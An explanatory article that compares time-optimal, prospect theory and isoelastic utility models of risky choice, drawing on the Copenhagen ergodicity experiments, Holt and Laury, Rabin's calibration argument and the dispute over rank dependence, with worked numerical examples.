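# Comparing time-optimal, prospect theory and isoelastic utility models of risky choice on individual decisions

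## What is being compared, and on what data

A model of risky choice is a formula that predicts which of the available options a person will pick. Economists have long used isoelastic utility, which gives each person a fixed degree of caution. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 because people's choices repeatedly departed from utility theory's predictions. The time-optimal model is newer and draws heavily on physics. In this model, people adjust their caution to the way their wealth grows and shrinks.

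All three models apply to the same kind of decision, so researchers can compare them on each person's choices. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) compares all three on 18 people in Copenhagen. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment there, with 58 people and a preregistered analysis plan, but compares the time-optimal model only with fixed utility.

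### The record of one person's choices

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) defines a gamble as a set of possible changes in monetary wealth with their probabilities. In the Copenhagen experiments, each gamble has two equally likely outcomes. The participant sees two gambles side by side on a screen and presses a button to choose one. Meder and colleagues gave each person 312 such choices in each of two sessions, while Skjold and colleagues used 160 per session.

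Here is how such a record might begin. The person is invented, but the amounts (in points) are ones that Skjold and colleagues used.

| Trial | Wealth | Left gamble | Right gamble | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1000.0 | +440.5 or −305.5 | +210.5 or −49.0 | right |
| 2 | 951.0 | +309.5 or −407.0 | +108.5 or −144.5 | right |
| 3 | 1059.5 | +440.5 or −241.5 | +309.5 or −144.5 | left |
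| 4 | 1500.0 | +210.5 or −144.5 | +440.5 or −407.0 | left |

Real participants saw abstract images rather than numbers, and had learned earlier in the session how each image changes wealth. The experimenter sets the gambles and a coin toss decides the outcome, so the participant determines only the last column, the sequence of left and right choices that the models have to account for. In every row, one gamble contains both the best and the worst of the four outcomes, so each choice shows whether the person preferred the wider or the narrower gamble. One choice reveals very little about a person's taste for risk, but a few hundred, spread over many different pairs, can measure it fairly well.

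### Expected value, utility and risk aversion

Take a person with 1,000 kroner who can bet on a fair coin: heads brings 500 kroner, tails costs 400. The expected value of the bet is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

½ × 500 − ½ × 400 = 50 kroner.

Someone who cares only about expected value takes the bet, but many people would turn it down. The standard explanation, which dates to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, is that an extra krone matters less to a person who already has many. A utility function expresses this by assigning a number to every level of wealth. The person then picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

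Suppose this person's utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Keeping the 1,000 kroner gives a utility of ln 1000 ≈ 6.91. The bet leads to 1,500 or 600 kroner, so its expected utility is ½ × 7.31 + ½ × 6.40 ≈ 6.86. The person therefore refuses the bet, despite its expected gain of 50 kroner. To this person, the bet is worth the same as receiving 949 kroner for sure.

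This is risk aversion, meaning that the person values a gamble at less than its expected value. It comes from the curve of the utility function. If the function were a straight line instead of a logarithm, expected utility and expected value would always rank gambles the same way, and the person would be risk neutral. A function that curves upward makes the person risk seeking.

The calculation depends on which wealth is counted. The Copenhagen studies count only in-game wealth, the money or points a participant holds inside the experiment, which starts at 1,000 kroner or 1,000 points. They leave out salaries and savings. With logarithmic utility, this choice can change the predicted decision. If the same person has another 9,000 kroner in the bank and it is counted, the bet raises expected utility slightly, from 9.210 to 9.214, and the person now accepts. So any statement that someone "has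 logarithmic utility" in these experiments refers to in-game wealth, and Meder and colleagues make no claim about how their participants handle real wealth outside the laboratory.

### Additive and multiplicative dynamics

The dynamics of a gamble are the rule by which its outcomes change wealth. Under additive dynamics each outcome adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the person has at the time. With two of the changes from Skjold and colleagues' additive session:

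1000 + 309.5 − 49.0 = 1260.5.

Under multiplicative dynamics each outcome multiplies current wealth by a fixed factor. With two factors from their multiplicative session:

1000 × 1.184 × 0.649 ≈ 768.4.

The additive gain of 309.5 points is the same for rich and poor, while the factor 1.184 adds 184 points for someone with 1,000 and 368 for someone with 2,000. Scoring points in a game is usually additive. Investments and compound interest are multiplicative, and Peters and Gell-Mann think most real wealth is closer to multiplicative. In their example, an additive model gives a millionaire and a person with nothing the same chance of gaining $10,000, which is hard to believe.

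An additive gamble and a multiplicative one can be identical for a single toss. At a wealth of 1,000 kroner, "+500 or −400" and "×1.5 or ×0.6" are the same bet. Over many tosses, however, they can leave players with very different amounts. If heads and tails come up ten times each, the additive player ends with 1000 + 5000 − 4000 = 2,000 kroner. The multiplicative player ends with about 349 kroner, because each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

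Yet the expected value of the multiplicative bet rises by 5% per toss, to about 2,650 kroner after twenty. A few players who get many heads pull up the average, while about three in four finish with less than they started with. Over a long run of tosses, a single player can expect wealth to change at the time-average growth rate, which for this coin is a loss of roughly 5% per toss. Peters and Gell-Mann use the same coin, starting from one dollar, to argue that expected wealth is a poor guide for someone who faces the tosses one after another.

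### What each model claims

Under isoelastic utility, each person's utility function has its own curvature, which stays the same whether wealth changes additively or multiplicatively.

Under prospect theory, a person sees outcomes as gains and losses relative to a reference point and weighs them using their own parameters, which also stay the same under both dynamics.

Under the time-optimal model, everyone always wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible over time. The utility function that achieves this depends on the dynamics, and is linear when they are additive and logarithmic when they are multiplicative.

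Isoelastic utility and prospect theory therefore allow a person to be more or less willing to take risks, but not to change systematically between sessions. The time-optimal model requires a change of a particular size, which makes it easier to refute. Its proponents count this in its favour, and Peters and Gell-Mann complain that utility functions are so general that they predict little. However, expected utility theory does not forbid a person's utility function from changing. Skjold and colleagues test the version in which it is stable within each person, which they acknowledge is one specific interpretation of the theory.

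The comparison treats all three as descriptive models, which are meant to predict what people do. A normative model is a rule for how people ought to choose, so evidence that everyone breaks it need not count against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, expected utility theory still has support as a normative model, but researchers no longer generally accept it as an adequate description of how people choose. The entry also describes an experiment in which executives violated several of the theory's principles and then heard arguments for and against those principles. They tended to correct circular choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) but were much less willing to correct some other violations.

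The time-optimal model has two roles that are easy to confuse, because Peters and Gell-Mann propose growth over time both as a definition of rationality and as a first guess about behaviour. Logarithmic utility makes wealth grow fastest under multiplicative dynamics, but this mathematical fact is not evidence that people have logarithmic utility. Only their choices can show whether they do, and a model that gives terrible financial advice could still predict those choices best.

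### Why one person at a time

A model can fit the average of many people's choices even if none of them follows it. This is the drawback of fitting the models to everyone's combined choices, although doing so would be much simpler.

Suppose half the people in a group weigh gains and losses equally, and the other half weigh losses three times as heavily as gains. If they are offered coin tosses with a possible loss of 400 kroner, the first half accept when the possible gain exceeds 400 kroner, and the second half accept only when it exceeds 1,200. On average the group weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, so a model of the average person predicts acceptance above 800 kroner. That prediction is wrong about the second half when the gain is 1,000 kroner and about the first half when it is 600. Between 400 and 1,200 kroner, the group accepts exactly half the time, which looks like the behavior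 of one hesitant person even though nobody in the group hesitates.

A test of the time-optimal model could go wrong in the same way because, as the Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* puts it, "averages don't have psychological processes". If half the participants raised their risk aversion between sessions by twice the predicted amount and the other half didn't change theirs, the average would match the prediction exactly, but every participant would contradict it.

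This is a problem for prospect theory in particular, because textbooks tend to present it through the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, such as a median loss aversion of 2.25. *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?* by Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang describes seven hypothetical people who all follow the theory's equations and whose median parameters equal the published ones. Their loss aversion ranges from 0.001 to 9.95, and three of the seven give losses less weight than gains. Each person violates at least one of the patterns for which the theory is famous.

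Their argument also applies to real percentages. One of those patterns has four parts: people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss likely. If the published figures of 88%, 80%, 78% and 87% are read as the shares of people who show each part, the share who show all four could be anywhere from 33% to 78%. One participant in the 1992 study took the risky option in only 16% of the choices with unlikely gains and in 80% of those with unlikely losses, the opposite of what the pattern predicts for those two parts. A typical chooser therefore can't stand in for everybody. As Regenwetter and colleagues point out, this doesn't refute prospect theory. Its parameters can differ from person to person, and with the right values it may describe that participant well.

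As early as 1994, John Hey and Chris Orme collected 200 choices from each of 80 people and fitted 11 models to each person separately. They wrote, "We assume that all subjects are different" (quoted in Harrison and Rutström's 2009 paper, *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*). Harrison and Rutström allowed both theories to apply within one sample, estimated how much support each had, and found substantial support for both. The right model may also differ between people in the comparison here.

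When each person is analyzed separately, a few hundred quick decisions leave a good deal of uncertainty about that person's parameters. Researchers often reduce this uncertainty by using some information from the rest of the group.

### The order of work

A comparison has seven steps, most of which correspond to advice in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019).

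1. **Specify the models.** Write each one as a formula and decide which parameters may vary between people. Wilson and Collins insist that the rivals should have a genuine chance of being right, so a crippled version of prospect theory would not do.
2. **Find gambles that separate them.** In the table above, straight-line and logarithmic utility agree on trials 1, 2 and 4. Only on trial 3 do they differ: the straight line favours the left gamble and the logarithm the right.
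3. **Add noise.** People make slips and change their minds, so each model needs a rule that turns a difference in utility into a probability of choosing left.
4. **Estimate the parameters.** Work out which values make each person's string of lefts and rights most plausible, and how uncertain those values are.
5. **Score the models.** Ask how well each accounts for the choices, with a penalty for flexibility, since a model with more parameters can fit more or less anything.
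6. **Check the method.** Simulate people who follow a known model and see whether the analysis identifies it. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating before the experiment as well, while there is still time to change the gambles.
7. **Judge the result.** Decide whether the experiment gave every model a fair chance, and how far the winner's success should carry beyond these participants and these gambles.

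## Specifying the isoelastic model, and what one parameter can capture

Isoelastic utility has the shortest formula of the three models. For wealth x and a risk aversion parameter η (the Greek letter eta),

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) if η ≠ 1,

u(x) = ln x if η = 1.

The logarithm is the limit of the fraction as η approaches 1. When η is very close to 1, x^(1−η) is almost exactly 1 + (1−η) ln x, so the fraction is almost exactly ln x. The −1 in the numerator is there only to produce this limit. It doesn't affect choices, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves their order unchanged.

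### Constant relative risk aversion

The slope of the isoelastic utility function, u′(x) = x^(−η), is the value of one more krone at wealth x. When wealth rises by 1%, this value falls by about η%. The slope changes at the rate u″(x) = −η x^(−η−1).

Economists measure risk aversion by comparing the two. Absolute risk aversion is −u″(x)/u′(x), which equals η/x for this formula. It describes a person's caution about a bet of fixed size, and it falls as the person gets richer. Relative risk aversion is the same quantity multiplied by wealth:

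−x u″(x)/u′(x) = x · η x^(−η−1) / x^(−η) = η.

Economists also call the isoelastic family constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, because its relative risk aversion does not depend on wealth. Relative risk aversion describes caution about bets that stake a fixed fraction of wealth.

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as a gamble. Take again the person with 1,000 kroner and a coin toss that leads to 1,500 or 600. For any η other than 1, the certainty equivalent is

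[½ × 1500^(1−η) + ½ × 600^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)).

At η = 0.5, this means averaging the square roots of 1500 and 600, which are 38.73 and 24.49, and squaring the result. At η = 2, it means averaging 1/1500 and 1/600 and taking the reciprocal of the result.

| η | Certainty equivalent (kroner) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,050 | accept |
| 0.5 | 999 | refuse, barely |
| 1 | 949 | refuse |
| 2 | 857 | refuse |

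The decision changes at an η of about 0.49. If people make no mistakes, those who refuse the gamble have an η above 0.49 and those who accept it have an η below that. Other gambles have different thresholds, so a long series of choices can narrow the range of possible values for a person's η.

### The advantages of a single number

The time-optimal model's linear and logarithmic utility functions are the isoelastic cases η = 0 and η = 1, so a researcher can estimate η freely in each session and check whether the estimate is close to the predicted value.

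The formula also suits multiplicative gambles, because multiplying every amount in a choice by the same factor k doesn't change the ranking of the options. Every power x^(1−η) is multiplied by k^(1−η) or, with logarithmic utility, every option's expected utility rises by ln k. So a person with η = 1 values "×1.5 or ×0.6" at 94.9% of current wealth, whether that is 1,000 kroner or 50,000. Wakker (2008) points out in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* that no other family of utility functions preserves rankings in this way.

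With additive gambles, however, the same person's choice depends on their balance. They refuse "+500 or −400" at 1,000 kroner, are indifferent at 2,000 and accept above that. A participant whose balance grows during an additive session should therefore become more willing to take such gambles even though η stays constant, so an analysis has to use the balance at each choice.

Since η has no units, it is the same whether payoffs are in kroner, points or dollars, so people can be compared by their values of η. This works only if the analysis allows a wide enough range of values. Wakker describes the common mistake of fitting only positive powers of x, which rules out every η above 1. In his example, η = 1.52 fits a cautious person's choices almost perfectly, but a researcher who considers only positive powers finds that the fit keeps improving as η approaches 1 and never becomes good. This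 mistake would be serious in a test of the time-optimal model, because it would push the estimates for very cautious people towards 1, the value that the model predicts under multiplicative dynamics.

### Zero wealth and the Allais pattern

As wealth approaches zero, utility falls without limit if η is 1 or more, so no prize can make up for even a tiny chance of losing everything. Risk aversion can also be extreme when only part of a person's wealth is at stake. A person with 1,000 kroner and η = 2 refuses any coin toss that could cost 500 kroner, even if the other side pays a billion.

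For most values of η, the formula gives no usable utility for negative balances. Unlike multiplicative gambles with positive factors, additive gambles can make a positive balance negative. For example, three losses of 407 points turn a balance of 1,000 into −221. An experimenter has to prevent this or change the formula. Wakker suggests cutting utility off at some low level or adding a small constant to every amount, but he warns that such changes can affect many choices if the data include both positive and negative amounts.

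The formula also can't produce the Allais pattern, in which people reverse their preference between two gambles when a part common to both changes. Under expected utility the common part cancels, whatever the value of η. This failure cannot show up in the main Copenhagen gambles, because every outcome there has a probability of one half and the pattern requires varying probabilities.

### Raising the stakes

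If relative risk aversion is constant and x stands for the prize alone, multiplying all the prizes in a choice by 20 should not change the decision. Holt and Laury (2002) tested this in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* with a menu of ten choices between option A, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier option B, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was 10% in the first choice and rose by ten percentage points per choice to 100% in the last.

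Someone who cares only about expected value picks A four times and then switches to B. More cautious people switch later, so the number of safe choices gives a range for η. Four safe choices imply an η between −0.15 and 0.15, and six imply one between 0.41 and 0.68.

People made the low-stakes choices first and later faced the same menu with much larger prizes. In the sessions with the largest prizes, option A paid $180 or $144 and option B paid $346.50 or $9.

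| Scale of prizes | People in these sessions | Safe choices, hypothetical prizes | Safe choices, real prizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ×1 | 212 | – | about 5.2 |
| ×20 | 175 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| ×50 | 19 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| ×90 | 18 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious as the prizes grew, but only when the money was real. In the sessions with prizes at 20 times the original scale, not everyone faced both real and hypothetical prizes. Of the 150 people who chose among real ones, 84 made more safe choices than before and 20 made fewer. At 90 times the scale, six of the 18 people avoided any chance of the $9 outcome by taking B only when it paid $346.50 for certain.

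Holt and Laury replaced isoelastic utility with a formula that has one more parameter and lets relative risk aversion grow with the prize. With their estimates, relative risk aversion is about 0.3 at $2 and 1.2 at $180. The formula fits the averages well.

The low stakes always came first, and *Measuring Risk Aversion and the Wealth Effect* (Heinemann, 2005) reports that a follow-up by Harrison and others found that this order by itself makes people more cautious at the higher stakes. The order could explain a substantial part of the increase, though not all of it. The curve of the utility function may not be responsible either. *Rationality on the rise* (Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues, 2010) attributes the increase mainly to a change in how most people weigh the probabilities of large gains, which an isoelastic model cannot represent.

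### Which wealth is x?

Holt and Laury's conclusion also depends on leaving out the money people had outside the laboratory. Whether x includes that money probably affects the estimate of η more than any other decision. The table below shows the same coin toss for 500 or −400 kroner, for a person with 1,000 kroner in the game and different amounts elsewhere.

| Outside wealth counted | Total x | Value of the toss at η = 1 | η at which the person is indifferent |
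| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | −51 | 0.5 |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | +40 | 5 |
| 99,000 | 100,000 | +49 | 50 |

With 99,000 kroner outside the game, a person with logarithmic utility values the toss within one krone of its expected gain of 50 kroner and is nearly risk neutral. The last column shows that a person who is just indifferent to this toss has an η of 0.5, 5 or 50, depending on which bank accounts the researcher includes. Because absolute risk aversion is η/x, a person with ten times the wealth needs roughly ten times the η to be equally cautious about a fixed sum. In an example of Wakker's, a person gives up $1 of expected value to avoid the risk in an even chance of $200 or $400. That choice implies an η of 0.06 if only the payoffs are counted, but an η of 20 if the person has another $100,000 and it is included.

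In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin turned this into a general argument against utility functions of total wealth. Suppose someone would refuse a coin toss to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth. The refusal means that gaining $110 would add less utility than losing $100 would remove, so on average each dollar gained is worth less than 10/11 of each dollar lost. If the utility function never gets steeper as wealth rises, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is therefore worth less than 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. The same holds for each further $210, so after 100 such increases, when the person is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start.

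Large gains therefore add almost no utility. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, quote one of Rabin's cases: someone who refuses the small bet at all wealth levels from $100 to $300,000 must, with $290,000, also refuse a coin toss to lose $2,000 or gain $12 million, which hardly anyone would refuse. In the isoelastic model, refusing the small bet at $290,000 requires an η of about 263, and a person with that η would not risk even $800 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

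Rabin's premise is that a person refuses small bets over a wide range of wealth. Harrison and colleagues object that nobody had shown this in the same person. They gave 590 students 28 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with a slightly higher expected value, and varied the sure amount from $15 to $135. The estimated probability of the safe choice was 68% at $15 and 33% at $135. They conclude that the premise is false for these students.

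The change in behaviour they found is also easier to understand if x is mostly the money in front of the students. One of their gambles risked $8 to win $10. A student with logarithmic utility of the laboratory money alone would refuse it at $15 and accept it at $135. If the student also counted $10,000 in savings, the formula would predict acceptance both times, and another $120 would make practically no difference.

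Heinemann reached a similar view by reanalysing Holt and Laury's data. He looked at the 160 people who switched from A to B at most once in each menu, and asked how much outside wealth each would have to count for a single η to fit their choices at both low and high stakes. Some amount works for 144 of them, but it is often tiny. The median person made five safe choices at low stakes and six at 20 times the stakes, which fits a single η only if counted wealth is no more than $7.50. If everyone counted more than $50, 92 of the 160 would have relative risk aversion that falls with wealth, and only 12 would have the rising relative risk aversion that Holt and Laury reported. When Heinemann estimated counted wealth for the whole group, using Holt and Laury's more flexible formula, he got 19 cents.

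The isoelastic model can thus still fit most people's choices when the stakes change, but only if the amount of wealth they count is added as a second parameter. That amount may also depend on the setting. *Asset Integration and Attitudes Toward Risk*, by Andersen, Cox and colleagues, used detailed data on the personal wealth of Danish participants and found that they behaved as if they counted part of it.

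The axioms of expected utility theory leave open whether x is total wealth, income or something else. The Copenhagen studies use in-game wealth, which is more than the prize of one gamble and much less than a person's total wealth. This is a reasonable choice for an experiment in which the balance is what grows, but a participant who also had a month's salary in mind would look closer to risk neutral.

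### Estimates of relative risk aversion

Published estimates vary as much as all this would suggest. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 of them from 92 studies. These studies inferred risk aversion from how people's consumption moves with asset returns, not from choices between gambles. Their models separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift spending over time.

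*People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), the working paper for this meta-analysis, reports an average estimate of 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. Much of the size of these averages comes from publication bias, because researchers and journals tend to discard negative or statistically insignificant estimates. After correction for this bias, the mean is 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

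Elminejad and colleagues advise against reading that 1 as support for logarithmic utility. In models of consumption over time, logarithmic utility also fixes how readily people move spending between years, and what it implies doesn't fit the evidence. Also, x in these studies is consumption, so the number can't simply be applied to a balance in a game.

Laboratory estimates are lower. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found a mean of 0.33 for gains. Most of the experiments measured x from zero gain, and the models fitted to them usually had a separate parameter for probabilities, which can account for some of the caution that an isoelastic model would attribute to η. The best predictor of a study's result was how it elicited choices. For example, lists of choices gave less curvature than single choices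 between two gambles. A change in η between two sessions is therefore much easier to interpret if both sessions use the same kind of choice and the same definition of x.

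## Specifying prospect theory, and what its extra parameters buy

Isoelastic utility cannot produce the Allais pattern, and it explains the refusal of small bets only if people ignore most of their wealth. Prospect theory can explain both, but it needs more parameters. The version in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) has up to five per person: two for the curvature of value, one for loss aversion and two for the treatment of probabilities.

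### Gains, losses and the value function

Prospect theory applies to changes in wealth, so x now stands for a gain or loss from a reference point, which is usually what the person has at the moment. The value of a change is

v(x) = x^α if x ≥ 0,

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α if x < 0.

The exponent α, the value curvature, is normally below 1, so an increase in a gain from 100 to 200 kroner matters more than an increase from 1,100 to 1,200. The same is true of losses. This favours caution with gains but risk-taking with losses. Losing 200 kroner is less than twice as bad as losing 100, so a person may prefer a coin toss between losing 200 and losing nothing over a certain loss of 100.

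The loss aversion parameter λ multiplies every loss. If λ is 2, losing 100 kroner counts twice as much as gaining 100.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters for 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who compared gambles with sure amounts in three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of $25. They allowed gains and losses to have different exponents, but the median was 0.88 for both. The median λ was 2.25.

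### Probability weighting

A weighting function w turns each stated probability p into a decision weight. Tversky and Kahneman used the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, w(p) equals p, so the person does not distort probabilities. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which gives the following weights.

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
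| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.945 |

People overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. Tversky and Kahneman found that the formula works reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%. It is less reliable outside that range, because people may greatly overweight a tiny chance or ignore it.

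### A coin toss and a long shot

Take the coin toss from before, which brings 500 kroner or costs 400. With the median parameters,

v(500) = 500^0.88 ≈ 237.2,

v(−400) = −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −438.5.

The value of the gamble is the weighted sum:

0.421 × 237.2 − 0.454 × 438.5 ≈ −99.3.

Doing nothing has a value of 0, so this person refuses the toss, which is as unattractive to them as a certain loss of 74 kroner. The calculation doesn't include the person's balance, so they would refuse at both 1,000 kroner and 50,000, whereas a person with logarithmic utility would accept at 50,000.

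This person would need a possible gain of about 1,096 kroner, or 2.74 times the loss, to accept. The multiple is larger than λ because losing gets slightly more weight than winning and the value of a gain rises more slowly than the gain. However, the median participant in the 1992 experiment wanted only $202 to risk losing $100, while the median parameters imply $274. The two figures can differ because combining the median of each parameter does not necessarily reproduce the median participant's choice.

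Now take a 5% chance of winning $100. Its value is

0.132 × 100^0.88 ≈ 7.6,

which is also the value of a sure $10, since 10^0.88 ≈ 7.6. The expected value is only $5, so this person would rather have the gamble than a sure $9. A person with isoelastic utility would do that only if η were negative, which would also mean seeking risk at every other probability.

The table compares this gamble with three others from the experiment.

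| Gamble | Expected value | Value at the median parameters | Median participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

These are the four parts of the pattern that Regenwetter and colleagues examined. People's attraction to unlikely gains and aversion to unlikely losses may help explain why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the parameters to these same answers, so the good match in the last three rows is not an independent test. However, they found the whole pattern in 22 of the 25 participants, with some variation from choice to choice.

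### Why the 1992 version uses ranks

The simplest way to weight probabilities is to replace each p with w(p), whatever the other outcomes are. Kahneman and Tversky used nearly this method in 1979. The method causes few problems when a gamble has two or three outcomes, but it can give absurd results when the gamble has many.

*A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023) describes a lottery with 100 equally likely outcomes. One is zero, and the other 99 are slightly different amounts just above 1 krone. If each 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055, the 99 weights add up to about 5.5, and the lottery seems to be worth 6.90 kroner. Someone who followed this rule would pay 5 kroner for a ticket that never pays much more than 1 krone.

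Such a choice violates stochastic dominance, the principle that nobody should choose an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching some. Kahneman and Tversky had at first assumed that people spot obviously dominated options and discard them before they value the rest. In 1992 they replaced this assumption with an idea that the economist John Quiggin had published ten years earlier. The weight of a gain now depends on its rank among the outcomes:

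weight = w(chance of this gain or a better one) − w(chance of a better one).

For losses, the count starts from the worst outcome. The result is called cumulative prospect theory. At the median γ for gains, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.186 if it belongs to the best outcome, 0.051 if there is a 45% chance of something better and a 45% chance of something worse, and 0.288 if it belongs to the worst outcome of a gamble with only gains. The extremes therefore count more than the middle. In Wakker's lottery, the 99 weights now add up to w(0.99), or 0.912, and the ticket is worth about 0.90 kroner.

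### What the extra parameters explain

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described the pattern now named after him. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's versions, people first choose between a sure 2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from each, so under expected utility nobody's preference should change. Yet many people take the sure amount in the first choice and the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second.

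Prospect theory can reproduce this. If the value of 2,400 is set to 1, the value of 2,500 is 1.037 at the median α. The gamble in the first choice is then worth

0.334 × 1.037 + (0.912 − 0.334) × 1 ≈ 0.924,

which is less than the 1 of the sure amount. In the second choice, the 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 0.334 × 1.037 ≈ 0.346, and the 34% chance of 2,400 is worth 0.339. The difference comes from the shape of w. Giving up the last percentage point before certainty costs 0.088 in weight, but going from 34% to 33% costs only 0.005.

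The 1992 median parameters don't produce the pattern in every case. In Allais's original problem, the alternative to the sure amount was a gamble with a 10% chance of a top prize five times as large, an 89% chance of the sure amount and a 1% chance of nothing. With these parameters, the option with the top prize has the higher value in both choices, so there is no reversal.

Tversky and Kahneman also found the pattern when the probabilities were unknown. They offered 156 money managers hypothetical bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, and 53% made the pair of choices that expected utility rules out.

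Loss aversion explains a different set of choices. A person with the median parameters refuses a coin toss to lose $100 or gain $110 at any level of wealth, but accepts one to lose $2,000 or gain $12 million, because they always require a gain of at least 2.74 times the loss. Rabin's argument therefore does not apply to this model.

The reference point also has some direct support. In the 1992 experiment, participants stated how much a coin toss that could lose $50 would have to pay on a win to be as attractive as one that would lose $20 or win $50. The median answer was $112, so they wanted $62 more in gains to make up for $30 more in losses. The experimenters then added $70 to the three fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose. An extra $29 was then enough to make up for the same $30. A smooth utility function of wealth seems unlikely to change so much within $70.

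In 2020 an international team repeated 17 of the 20 questions from 1979 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, updating the amounts to current local money. Of the 16 questions that had originally shown a clear preference, 15 showed one in the same direction when the answers were pooled. Twelve of the 13 contrasts between pairs of questions, each of which tests an effect such as the Allais pattern, also replicated. Within single countries, 81% of the effects for individual questions were significant and in the original direction. About three-quarters of the effects were smaller than in 1979, and the switch from caution about gains to risk seeking about losses was the least reliable.

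Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in these contrasts, but this figure overstates the support for it, because the theory permits every choice that expected utility permits. Choices that only prospect theory could explain made up 47%. These results are good evidence that the group patterns are real and not peculiar to a few universities. They have less bearing on the numerical model, since the questions were hypothetical and the team did not estimate α, λ or γ from the answers.

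### The dispute over rank dependence

In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) tested whether decision weights depend on rank. One of the gambles in their main experiment had a 30% chance of $24, a 30% chance of $18 and a 40% chance of a third amount. They raised the $24 to $29 and measured how far the $18 had to fall before people were indifferent between the old gamble and the new one. Then they varied the third amount, so that the $24 was the middle outcome when the third amount was $34 and the best outcome when it was $21. If weights depend on rank, the $24 should have a larger weight when it is the best outcome, so people should give up more of the $18. With the 1992 weighting function and a nearly straight value function, the reduction should rise from about $1.80 to $3.40.

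In fact the relative weights hardly changed. *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports changes between −3% and +3%. Bernheim and Sprenger also varied the probabilities and found strongly distorted weights, so the small changes can't be explained by people taking probabilities almost at face value. Cumulative prospect theory cannot account for both findings, as Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) point out in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*. People also did not violate dominance in the way that weights without ranks would imply. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes, which they call complexity aversion.

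Wakker replies that the experiments measured shortcuts, not preferences. An extra $5 with a probability of 30% is worth $1.50 on average, so people had little reason to think carefully about a long list of choices. The third amount was also the same in both gambles, so people could ignore it, in which case its rank would not affect their choices. Bernheim and Sprenger ran a smaller experiment without a common amount, but the stakes were still low. An earlier experiment by Wakker, Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg used the same kind of trade-off with changes of at least €20, and its main results supported rank dependence. Wakker also counts nine papers in which people mostly preferred more outcomes, compared with three that found complexity aversion and five with mixed results.

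These objections weaken the test, but other evidence also counts against rank dependence. In his experiment with Diecidue and Zeelenberg, Wakker found that some weights changed although the ranks had not, and Michael Birnbaum and colleagues repeatedly found weights that moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. Wakker lists 59 findings that contradict prospect theory, but he defends it because it has many more successes and, in his view, no better rival. The dispute matters little for gambles with only two outcomes, because the 1979 and 1992 versions of the theory give them the same values if gains and losses share one weighting function.

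### Choices that the theory leaves to the analyst

Prospect theory has no rule for finding the reference point, so the researcher has to decide which outcome counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Tversky and Kahneman describe a first phase in which people frame a choice as gains and losses, but they acknowledge that no formal theory of this phase exists.

Suppose a participant started an experiment with 1,000 kroner, now has 1,500, and can take a coin toss for +500 or −250. If the reference point is the current balance, the toss has a value of about −32 at the median parameters, so the participant refuses. If the reference point is the starting balance, every outcome is a gain. The toss leads to a total gain of 1,000 or 250, with a value of about 258, while refusing keeps the gain of 500, with a value of 237, so the participant accepts. A researcher who can choose the reference point after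 seeing the data can explain either decision.

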